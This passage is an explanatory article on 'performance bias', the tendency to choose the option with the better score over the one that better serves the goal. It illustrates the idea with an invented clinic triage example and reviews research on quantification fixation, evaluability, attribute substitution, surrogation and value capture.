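# Performance bias: why people choose the option with the better score when it serves the goal less well

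## The choice between a high score and a good fit

Performance bias is the tendency to give an option's score more weight than it deserves as evidence of how well the option serves the chooser's goal. The score might be a school's exam results, a restaurant's star rating, a fund's return last year, or the share of test questions that an AI system gets right. People who ignored such scores would often choose worse. But a score leaves things out, and people often follow it even when what it leaves out matters more to them than what it measures. Researchers in psychology, accounting and human-computer interaction have each studied parts of this behaviour, and they explain it in different ways.

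An invented clinic makes the problem concrete. The clinic wants software that picks out the patients who need urgent care. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are urgent and 950 can wait, and two tools produce these results:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients found | 15 | 45 |
| Urgent patients missed | 35 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 95 |
| Patients sorted correctly | 960 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |

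Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 patients that a tool puts in the right group. Tool A correctly classifies 15 urgent patients and 945 others, so its accuracy is 96%. Tool B correctly classifies 45 urgent patients and 855 others, so its accuracy is 90%. Tool A has the higher score, but it misses 35 of the 50 urgent patients the clinic wanted the software to find, while Tool B misses 5.

The clinic's *goal* is whatever it is trying to achieve, measured or not, which in this case is to see urgent patients in time without overwhelming the staff. The *score* is the accuracy rate on each tool's label, which is meant to show how well the tool performs. *Fit* is how well a tool serves the goal in ways the score doesn't measure. Accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a tool makes, and B fits far better in that respect. A *conflict choice* is one in which one option has the better score and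 another serves the goal better. The *misaligned option* is the one that serves the goal less well, whatever its score.

Whether B really does serve the goal better depends on how bad the two kinds of mistake are. Let one missed urgent case do as much harm as *k* false alarms. Tool A then does 35*k* + 5 units of harm and tool B does 5*k* + 95. B does less harm when

35*k* + 5 > 5*k* + 95, which simplifies to *k* > 3.

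B is therefore the better tool for anyone who thinks a missed urgent case is worse than three false alarms. If a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, A's errors are equivalent to 355 false alarms and B's to 145. Most clinicians would presumably consider a missed case much worse than three false alarms, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination and a missed case can lead to a death.

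Ranking the tools by accuracy amounts to setting *k* at 1, which treats sending home a patient who is having a heart attack as no worse than examining a healthy person too soon. A third tool that never flagged anybody would absurdly rank above B, because it would be right about all 950 patients who can wait, which would make it 95% accurate, five points higher than B.

A director could still have good reason to buy A. Only 45 of the 140 patients B flags are urgent, while 15 of A's 20 flags are correct. In a clinic with very few doctors, B's 95 false alarms might delay care for the real emergencies enough to bring *k* below three. A director who buys A for this reason has not made a mistake and never faced a conflict choice.

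### When the choice of tool A is a bias

Buying A is biased only if the goal is the chooser's own, information about fit was available, and the chooser gave the score more weight than it deserved as evidence.

The condition about the goal is easy to overlook. A purchasing clerk who is told to buy the most accurate tool, and buys A, has done the job correctly. Any bias belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. Experiments have the same difficulty, because participants may not adopt the goal the researcher gives them. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people played a game in which they and an AI agent caught moving targets for points. The stated goal was the highest possible team score, and the screen showed the points. Participants tried two of five agents and picked the one they preferred. One agent planned its moves as if the human were not there. It collected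 the most points of any agent, and when targets were scarce, its teams also scored highest. Yet participants picked it in only 20% of its comparisons with other agents when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful.

The human's and the agent's points did little to predict these choices. People preferred agents whose points were close to their own, and most of their written reasons were about teamwork. Participants in the scarce-target games mostly chose badly for the researchers' goal, erring in the opposite direction from performance bias, but they chose well if the goal was to have a partner who lets you take part. The result is also evidence against the claim that people always follow the top score.

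*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) turns this worry into a general standard, which asks whether a rational agent who perfectly perceived the information in the experiment could have used it to identify the best response. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that information, even if another action would have turned out better. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast justified it has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Participants also need to know how the researchers will grade their answers, because otherwise they guess, and different people end up solving different problems.

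Much of the literature does not meet this standard. Hullman and her co-authors examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decision-making. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. The clinic example would also fail if an experimenter showed participants the table without telling them how much harm a missed case does. Each participant would assume their own value of *k*, so the experimenter could not call a choice of A an error.

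People need information about fit in a form they can use. A director who saw only "96%" and "90%" in two brochures could not learn about the missed cases from those figures. Supplying more material does not always solve this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 100 participants, using AI agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man for different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's behaviour and had to identify which of the four goals it was pursuing. They were right 53.0% of the time with the best type of explanation, a video of the agent in a similar situation. With the other three types, they were right 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

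The participants were often highly confident anyway, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. This matters for choices between AI systems because how well a system fits the chooser's purpose depends largely on what the system pursues. A person who reads an explanation and then picks the misaligned agent may have followed the score too closely, or may have learned nothing from the explanation while believing they had. Their claim to have had the information and understood it is weak evidence of which happened.

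The remaining condition is that the chooser gives the score more weight than it deserves, and performance bias is that excess. The clinic is an unusually clear case because accuracy is just the number of correctly sorted patients divided by 1,000. A director who has the full table and has settled on a value of *k* learns nothing more from the accuracy rate and should give it no weight. In practice, people rarely have the full table. When they have only a score and some scattered hints about fit, the score deserves some weight, perhaps a lot.

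A single purchase cannot show whether a buyer gives the score too much weight. One director might think a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms but be overly impressed by the 96% score. Another might think a missed case is as bad as two false alarms and weigh everything correctly. Both would buy A. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on detecting the biases of people who use AI systems, states the problem more generally. A biased user in one environment behaves identically to an unbiased user in a suitably rescaled one. Watching them for longer does not help if the two remain equivalent. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the score without changing the fit, and see whether the choices change more than they should.

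### The name and its neighbours

"Performance bias" is not a standard name for this tendency, and no study of people choosing between AI agents seems to use it in this sense. The term has a much older meaning in medicine, which Catalog of Bias' *Performance bias* entry defines as systematic differences in the care that groups in a study receive, apart from the treatment under test. This happens when patients or staff know who is getting which treatment. In one weight-loss trial, people in the control group reported disappointment at getting only the usual care, which can change how they behave for the rest of the trial.

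Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, listed performance bias among the standard biases in an earlier edition of its handbook and linked it to the blinding of participants and personnel. Its current tool for judging trials no longer uses the name. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* that such terms are "used in different ways or may be unfamiliar". The medical meaning is unrelated to choosing by scores, so anyone searching for research on the clinic director's problem under this name will mostly find papers about trial design.

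The relevant research sits under other names, which overlap without being synonyms.

*Metric fixation* occurs when an organisation relies too heavily on selected metrics to judge and reward work. For example, a school may neglect everything its main test does not cover. The term describes how an institution is run, whereas even someone with no employer can show performance bias in a single choice.

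*Surrogation* means treating a measure as if it were the thing it should represent. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers surrogates by coming to believe that the survey result *is* customer satisfaction. This mistaken belief is one possible cause of performance bias, but a director can also overweight accuracy while knowing that accuracy and patient safety are different things.

*Automation bias* is following an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* describes it as over-trust that sets in when users grow complacent about delegating to a system. It can occur without a score, since a nurse who accepts every flag that tool B raises may never have seen an accuracy figure. An experiment with 290 people in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) helps to distinguish automation bias from performance bias. It compared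 an AI design built around recommendations with one built around hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations led them to accept less evidence as sufficient. This change in how much people check can occur even when there are no rival scores to compare.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because they work to raise it. In the clinic example, accuracy misleads the director even though nobody has gamed it. If the makers of tool A noticed that clinics buy on accuracy and adjusted the software to flag fewer patients, Goodhart's law would apply as well, and the director's bias would make the adjustment profitable.

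### Four explanations

If the director's choice of A passes all three conditions, one explanation is that numbers are easier to compare than words. It is easy to see that 96 is more than 90, but hard to weigh "misses many of the sickest patients" against a percentage, so the attribute given as a number gets extra weight. Psychologists call this quantification fixation. If it explains the choice, the director's preference for A should weaken considerably once the missed cases are also given as numbers, 35 against 5.

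Another explanation is surrogation, in which the director starts out wanting to find urgent patients but, after enough meetings about accuracy, just wants accuracy. More figures might not help much then, because the director is no longer thinking about the purpose that would make them matter. A reminder of what the software is for should help more.

Or the director may know that B is better but choose the most accurate tool because the board rewards high accuracy and the choice is easy to defend if a patient dies. If so, the choice should change when the rewards change or when the director no longer has to justify it. Better figures and reminders should make little difference, because the director already knows which tool is better.

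The last explanation is that following the score is usually sensible. Scores are often the best evidence a chooser has, and claims about fit can be vague or come from a salesperson. A director who rightly relies on accuracy for most purchases will sometimes rely on it for one where it is a poor guide. If so, people should stop following the score once they have solid evidence that it misleads them, and much of what looks like bias should disappear under the stricter tests that Hullman and her co-authors propose.

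These accounts also differ on whether people fail to notice the poor fit or avoid learning about it. The experiments in *Preference for Explainable AI* suggest that both happen. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI system that predicted default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants more often overrode its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the researchers framed the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that participants suspected the explanations would reveal discrimination and did not want to learn about it. Participants in a second experiment made a less deliberate mistake by undervaluing explanations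 even when these would have complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

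## First explanation: numbers are easier to compare than words

Some attributes are easier to compare than others. A $100 room is clearly $300 cheaper than a $400 room, but it is harder to say how much better "excellent" service is than "good" service. According to the first explanation, people give more weight to whatever is easiest to compare, which is usually a number. The clinic director could then give accuracy too much weight even if they understood it correctly and had no board to please.

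*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. It uses the term *comparison fluency* for how easy it is, and feels, to judge differences using the information given. Numbers are easy to subtract, so people become more sensitive to numerical differences between options, and they give more weight to attributes on which they notice differences. The result is quantification fixation, a shift towards whichever option is better on the attribute expressed as a number.

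The evidence comes from 21 preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Eight are in the main paper (9,303 participants) and 13 are in the supplement (13,936). The researchers count 20 as showing the effect, and the other tests a rival explanation.

### Swapping the format

In a typical experiment, two groups face the same trade-off between two attributes. Each group sees a different attribute as a number and the other in words, icons or bars. For example, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, and Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. Half saw the prices in figures and the ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw the ratings in figures, 3.0 and 5.0, and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so four cash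 symbols out of five meant $400. Of those who saw the ratings in figures, 51.6% chose Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices in figures.

With this design, the researchers don't have to decide which hotel a participant should prefer. Some people care more about money and others about comfort, but random assignment puts a similar mix of them in each group. If the format made no difference, the two groups would make similar choices. The table shows results from seven of the eight main experiments by Chang and colleagues. Each row gives the results for one option, which is better on one attribute and worse on the other.

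| Choice | Option followed | Chosen when its better attribute was the number | Chosen when its worse attribute was the number | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
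| Promotion | Likelier to advance, likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Hiring for a cash bonus | Better maths score, worse angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Real donation, in person | Better finance score, worse culture score | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Real donation, national US sample | Better finance score, worse culture score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The icons and words might have carried less information than the numbers. In the intern experiment, however, one grade was a letter, such as "A", and the other a percentage range, such as "93–97%", and most people who have been to school can read either. In the conference experiment, participants had a key in front of them showing that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. The effect was about as large as with the hotels.

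The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* rule out some other explanations. One is that people treat a number as a hint that an attribute matters. When 500 people said whether cost or distance mattered more in choosing a restaurant, 72.4% named cost when cost was shown as a number, and 76.4% named cost when distance was, a difference small enough to be chance. Another is that people underestimate gaps between bars. Of those who compared a numerical gap with an equal gap between two bars, 77.6% correctly judged them equal, and making this comparison before choosing did not reduce the effect.

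The two donation experiments involved real money. Participants decided which of two environmental charities would receive $1 from the researchers. The Natural Resources Defense Council scored higher on accountability and finance (96% to 85%), while The Nature Conservancy scored higher on culture and community (93% to 88%). As usual, participants saw one pair of scores as numbers and the other as bars. A similar vote on social media, with $1,000 going to the winner, attracted only 236 of the 1,000 people the researchers wanted. The charity with the higher finance score got 48.3% of the vote when the finance scores were shown as numbers and 35.6% when the culture scores were. The difference was typical in size, but with so few voters it fell just short of statistical significance.

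The hiring experiment is unusual because one attribute really was the better guide. Participants picked a real online worker and earned five cents for each question that worker had answered correctly in a trivia quiz. They saw the candidates' scores in two other games, the Math Game and one about judging angles. The maths score predicted trivia results better. People who saw it as a number relied on it more and earned 28 cents on average, while those who saw the angles score as a number earned 26 cents. Quantification fixation therefore helped the people who saw the maths score as a number. It produces performance bias only when people give the score too much weight, and most of the experiments have no outside standard for judging when they do.

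### Does ease of comparison cause the shift?

If people favour numbers because they are easy to compare, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage. Chang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 people who voted on two park proposals, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw ordinary scores, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With ordinary scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the effect disappeared and the difference was in the opposite direction.

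In a repeat with a smaller gap between the scores, using awkward numbers weakened the effect of the format less. The format shifted choices by about 34 points with ordinary numbers and about 25 with awkward ones. Ease of comparison clearly matters, but the two experiments give very different estimates of how much of the effect depends on it.

Discomfort with numbers seems to protect people somewhat from performance bias. In the national donation experiment, participants rated how comfortable they were with numbers and took a short test of their ability to use them. The effect was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but test scores made no reliable difference. The effect was about 42 points among those who felt comfortable but did badly on the test. Among those who felt uncomfortable but did well, it was about 20 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

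The weakest evidence for this explanation comes from people's own ratings. In two further experiments, participants rated how comfortable and confident they felt using each piece of information, and how easy it felt to use. They rated numbers higher, and people who felt a larger difference shifted their choices more. But adjusting for these ratings reduced the effect only from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, so they account for roughly a seventh of the effect in the first and a little under a fifth in the second. Ratings given after choosing are a crude measure, so the true share may be larger. Chang and colleagues think the effect probably has several causes, and they cannot separate how easy numbers are to compare from how easy they feel.

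### Judging one option at a time

Numbers can still have an advantage when people see only one option, even though they have nothing to compare it with. In a supplementary experiment, 1,000 people saw either Hotel Luxe or Hotel Milton and decided whether to book it. For Luxe, 72.4% chose to book when its rating was in figures and 40.2% when its price was in figures, a bigger difference than when people saw the hotels side by side. For Milton, the cheap hotel, the shares were 49.6% and 45.4%, which the researchers count as no difference. This result fits the theory poorly, because showing Milton's $100 price in figures should have made it more attractive.

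Luxe's result makes more sense because participants knew the possible range, so they could compare a 5.0 rating with the top of the scale without seeing another hotel. Hsee (1996) had already shown in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* how much such knowledge matters. An attribute is *evaluable* if people can tell whether a value is good or bad without comparing it with another option. In one of Hsee's experiments, 112 students set salaries for programmers who would use a fictional computer language. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70.

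Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. They knew what a good grade was, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot without seeing the other candidate's 10. Grades and experience were both given as numbers in every case, so something other than the format must have made grades count for more when students judged the candidates separately.

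A number can have little effect on people's judgments when they don't know its scale. In a study by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, 294 students rated a college applicant from 0 to 10 after seeing the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave an average of 5.13 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.84 to one with 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave averages of 3.04 and 8.30.

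People know that percentages run from 0 to 100, which helps explain why a figure like 96% can impress even in a brochure that mentions no competitor. But that scale may be the wrong one for judging the figure. In the clinic, a tool that flags nobody already scores 95%, so a director who judges 96% on a scale from 0 to 100 will think it much better than it is.

### Importance, matching units and needless specifications

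Related findings are sometimes grouped with this one, although they lead to different predictions. One is the *prominence effect*, the tendency to give the most important attribute more weight in a choice than in a task that requires an exact trade-off. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people about two road-safety programmes. One would cost $55 million and leave 500 deaths a year, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When asked to choose, 67% preferred the programme with fewer deaths. Other participants filled in a missing cost to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of them gave answers that implied the same preference.

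Deaths and dollars are both numbers, so format cannot explain this reversal. Prominence could work against performance bias. If a director thinks missed emergencies matter most, prominence should strengthen the preference for tool B in a direct choice. It favours tool A only if accuracy has come to seem the most important attribute.

*Scale compatibility* means that people give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve companies: last year's market value in dollars and this year's rank by profit. Half predicted this year's market value in dollars, and half predicted the company's rank by market value. When one company had the higher past market value and another had the better profit rank, students favoured the first 72% of the time if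 they answered in dollars, but only 39% of the time if they answered in ranks. The researchers estimated that past market value had 64% of the total weight in the dollar predictions and 32% in the rank predictions.

A hospital that makes its buyers score each bid out of 100 might therefore increase the influence of any attribute that already comes as a percentage. The effect should be weaker when buyers simply choose between two tools. When Slovic and colleagues had students predict which of two pupils would do better in a course, without giving a figure, matching units moved the result only from 49% to 56%.

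Researchers also disagree about how widely the principle applies. Slovic and his co-authors used it to explain why people often choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. They argued that people give winnings more weight when setting a price because prices and winnings are both in dollars. Two experiments in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* suggest that the reversal depends on whether people evaluate the bets together or separately, rather than on whether they choose or set a price.

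*Specification seeking* (Hsee, Yang, Gu and Chen, 2009) comes closest to the director's problem. It found that technical figures, such as a camera's megapixels, swayed people's choices even when people could try the products and the figures told them little or nothing new. The figures also affected what people chose more than what they liked. Participants had generated some of the specifications themselves, so it is hard to argue that they followed them as useful evidence about quality. Comparison fluency is a plausible explanation, since two figures are easier to rank than two experiences.

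### When people neglect numbers

A large body of research seems to suggest the opposite. Many people find numbers dry and hard to process, and one victim's story usually arouses more sympathy than statistics about thousands. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this at the start of their paper, and their results help to show when each effect should appear.

A number should have the most influence when it is in a simple form and the chooser can compare it with another number in the same units, or at least with a known range. It should have little influence when it stands alone on an unfamiliar scale, like the exam score, or when it takes work to decode, like 51/68. Much of the research on victims sets a story against a statistic, so readers have no second statistic for comparison, whereas a donor choosing between two charities that both publish percentages can compare them directly.

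Non-numerical attributes can also be easier to judge. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. The preference reversed when they saw the servings side by side. People can easily see whether a cup is full, but few know whether 8 ounces is a generous portion. People therefore give more weight to whichever attribute is easier to judge, and they favor numbers only because numbers are so often easier.

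People see quickly and intuitively which of two numbers is larger, but judging how much larger it is takes more effort and calculation (Schley, de Langhe and Long, 2020). If this applies to the director, he or she might give the top place in an accuracy ranking nearly the same weight whether the lead is six points or one. Chang and her co-authors suggest instead that numbers make people more sensitive to the *size* of differences. The swap experiments cannot settle this, because changing an attribute's format changes how easy it is to see both the order and the gap.

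Mayer and colleagues' game is harder for the theory to explain, because most participants passed over the highest-scoring AI partner even though the screen showed a number for points and none for teamwork. They had played with both agents, so they may have found it easy to tell which they had enjoyed more. If so, ease of comparison still explains the result, but only because the theory is flexible enough to count a feeling as easy to compare. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, the theory needs a separate measure of how easy the options are to compare, taken before people choose.

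### When fit is a number too

In the promotion experiment, 2,000 participants chose between two software engineers. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the firm, and the other had chances of 80% and 90%. Unlike the other experiments, this one included a group that saw both attributes as numbers and a group that saw both in words, with a key that equated "almost certain" with 95% and so on. These two groups made similar choices. The engineer more likely to advance got 27.9% of the choices with numbers only and 32.7% with words only, a difference that could be chance. That engineer's share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement was a number and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was a number.

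So the distortion comes from mixing formats, and putting both attributes in the same format removes it, at least in this experiment. This supports the prediction that the director's preference for tool A should weaken once the missed patients are also given as a number. How well such changes in presentation work as a remedy is a separate question. Because quantification fixation depends on mixed formats, it doesn't explain why one number should dominate the others in the many product choices that involve only numbers.

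Evaluability, meaning how easily people can tell whether a value is good, can explain part of the bias. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for CD players. One player had 0.003% sound distortion and held 5 discs, and the other had 0.01% and held 20. Students who saw a single player and knew only that less distortion was better offered an average of $212 for the 5-disc player and $256 for the 20-disc player. Other students, who also learned that most players had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%, offered $222 and $177. The distortion figure made a real difference only when students could tell a good value from a bad one.

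A figure for fit could also go unused if the reader has nothing to compare it with. Suppose tool A finds 30% of urgent patients and tool B finds 90%. A director who reads only about A, and doesn't know what such tools usually achieve, might not know how to judge the 30% and buy A for its accuracy. When both tools are in one table, the director can compare them, and the 60-point gap between 30% and 90% is at least as easy to see as the six-point gap in accuracy between 96% and 90%. If the director still prefers A, and believes a missed emergency is worse than three false alarms, the difficulty of comparing words with numbers can't be the cause.

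## Second explanation: the measure takes the place of the goal

Suppose the director has the whole table, can see that tool A misses 35 urgent patients and tool B misses 5, and still prefers A. According to the second explanation, the director has replaced the question of which tool will get urgent patients seen in time with the easier question of which tool is more accurate. The director can see the figures for missed patients but doesn't use them, because they have no bearing on the easier question.

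Psychologists describe this substitution as a slip that people correct once they notice it. Accountants have studied it among managers who work with performance measures. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more lasting change, in which people come to care about the measure itself and may be content to do so.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that many errors of judgment come from a single process, *attribute substitution*, which Kahneman also discussed in his Nobel lecture (Kahneman, 2002). Someone has to judge a *target attribute*, such as how well a tool would serve a clinic's patients, but can't readily think of an answer. They instead judge a related *heuristic attribute* that comes to mind, such as accuracy, and give the result as the answer to the original question. "96% beats 90%" then becomes "A is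 the better tool for us". Deliberate thinking could correct the substitution, but people usually accept the answer because the two attributes are related and the answer looks reasonable.

People who substitute the measure for the goal have understood the question. On Kahneman's account, they make the switch without noticing, and if they become aware of it, they adjust their answer or drop it. A director who thinks "the best tool" means "the most accurate tool" has misunderstood the question, which is a different problem.

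In one strict test, psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, rather dull student with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying each, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, so the fields whose students Tom resembled more tended to have fewer students (a correlation of −0.65). They also told the group judging likelihood that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity, taken when Tom was in high school. With such poor evidence, this group should have relied mostly on the sizes of the fields. Instead, their rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

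That figure compares group averages, so some individual students may well have considered size, but it still points to a difference from the first explanation. If numbers are merely easier to compare, the director should give the score too much weight but still give fit some, whereas a director who has substituted one question for another should give fit hardly any. A director who would switch to B if A missed 45 patients instead of 35 is weighing both attributes, though perhaps badly. A director who would buy A however many patients it missed is behaving much more like the students who judged Tom.

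People can substitute an attribute because they have just been thinking about it. Kahneman describes a survey by Strack, Martin and Schwarz that asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, presumably because students were still thinking about their love lives when they judged their lives as a whole. Clinic staff who spend an hour discussing accuracy before voting on which tool to buy might be affected in the same way.

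Knowing the relevant rule only sometimes prevents this kind of error. In another well-known problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and ranked eight statements about her present life by how likely they were. Most (89%) ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When people compared only those two statements, errors remained common among those without statistical training but became much less common among those with it. Putting the missed patients next to the accuracy rates should therefore help a director who already understands what the figures mean. It may not remove the bias entirely, because people who correct a first impression usually start from it and adjust too little.

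### Surrogation at work

Companies give managers an easier attribute to judge, such as a monthly score from a customer survey, and tell them that it represents the strategy. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term *surrogation* for managers treating such a score as the strategy itself.

They used attribute substitution to predict how pay would affect surrogation. A bonus that depends on one measure makes that measure especially easy to think of, so managers should surrogate most in that case. They should surrogate less when the bonus depends on several measures of the same strategy, presumably because no single measure can then replace the strategy in their minds. Two experiments supported the prediction.

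Participants still tended to favour the measure over the strategy when nobody paid them for it, and even when favouring it meant giving up money. People who are paid for a higher survey score may raise it for the money while understanding that the score isn't customer satisfaction. But a bonus can't explain a choice that lowers the chooser's earnings, so this finding is better evidence of surrogation than the comparison between one measure and several.

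An experiment without such a check is much harder to interpret. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, each with a stated saving and loss of water quality. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but participants read that poorer water could seriously affect the very old, the very young and the sick. Half received a fixed $5, and the other half 20% of the savings, converted from an experimental currency. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers counted as more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus.

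Akinyele argues that the bonus narrowed people's attention, so they overlooked the harm to water quality. But the experiment shows only that people respond to pay. Those on the bonus earned more by saving more, and they could have chosen the cheaper treatment with the sick and elderly fully in mind. The scenario also gives no way to tell which treatment a careful manager would have picked, so even the average of 4.56 may or may not reflect surrogation.

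### Surrogation without a bonus

If surrogation is a kind of attribute substitution, a measure that is easier to think about than the goal should be enough to cause it, even without a bonus. Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Surrogation Fundamentals* and found that managers who had a measure surrogated even when no pay was attached to it. Their results also support the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal separate.

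The same research group then looked for signs of this effort in the brain. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2022), they recorded brain activity while people thought about measures and about strategic objectives. The difference between the two resembled the known difference between concrete and abstract words. People seem to process a measure such as "survey score" somewhat like a concrete word, and an objective such as "customer satisfaction" somewhat like an abstract one. Greater brain activity and longer response times also went with less surrogation.

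This is what we would expect if people substitute the measure because it comes to mind more easily. But the link with response times is only a correlation. People who care more about a strategy might both think longer and surrogate less, in which case making people take longer would not reduce surrogation. There is firmer evidence that a person's relationship to the goal matters. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that people surrogate less when they have helped select the strategy.

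Pay may also produce surrogation by changing people's behaviour first and their beliefs afterwards. In an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley, published in 2019, a bonus for one measure led people to distort their decisions in its favour. They then changed their beliefs about how much that measure influenced the outcome, possibly because people dislike acting against their beliefs and it was too late to change their decisions. The effect was larger among people who said they valued consistency, which fits this explanation. A manager who starts pursuing a measure for the bonus might therefore come to believe that it is the right one to pursue.

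### Points that buy nothing extra

People will also pursue a number that has no strategy behind it. Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, studied what they call a *medium*, a token that people get as the immediate reward for their effort and can exchange for something they want. Points and money are both examples. In one experiment, students chose between two short jobs that paid in ice cream:

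| Job | Points (second group only) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 60 | Vanilla ice cream |
| 7 minutes | 100 | Pistachio ice cream |

The first group saw only the jobs and the ice cream, and about three quarters chose the shorter job and the vanilla. The second group earned points, with 40 more for the longer job, and then exchanged them for ice cream. Anything from 50 to 99 points could be exchanged for vanilla, and 100 points for pistachio. Each job therefore led to the same ice cream as before, yet more than half of this group worked the extra minute and took the pistachio, which most of the first group had turned down.

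Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, because 100 points look better than 60 whatever they can buy. They describe two other illusions. A fixed number of points can make an uncertain reward feel certain. Points that rise steadily with effort can hide that each extra bit of effort improves the reward by less than the one before. Spiller and Ariely (2020) connect the finding to an old observation about money, that people respond to the figure on a pay slip or a price tag even when what their money can buy hasn't changed.

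People in the ice cream experiment seem to have answered "which job earns more points?" instead of "which job and ice cream would I rather have?", which would be attribute substitution. But the first explanation predicts the same result, because the points were numbers and so were easier to compare than the flavours, which were words. An experiment with cash as the final reward would separate the two explanations better, because the cash amounts would be as easy to compare as the points. Substitution could still make people chase points even though they were no longer easier to compare.

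Some students may also have reasoned that a 100-point ice cream must be better than a 60-point one. That would be a sensible inference about an unfamiliar product, but most people presumably know whether they like pistachio. The result still suggests that a number can, within minutes, lead people to choose something they want less, even when no boss or bonus is involved.

### When people adopt the measure as a value

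So far the director has been making a mistake and would presumably want to know about it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) discusses people who might not want to know. It opens with a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday. They turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners with friends when they hadn't reached their daily target.

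In Nguyen's definition, *value capture* starts with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Nguyen described this last step as "the simplified version takes over" in a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

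People can use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel better may aim for a certain number of steps, and after a few months ask whether the walking has helped. If it hasn't, they try something else. Nguyen calls this controlled use, because the person still judges the step count against their fuller idea of health and can override it. Many cases of capture start this way, but the person never checks whether the proxy is helping.

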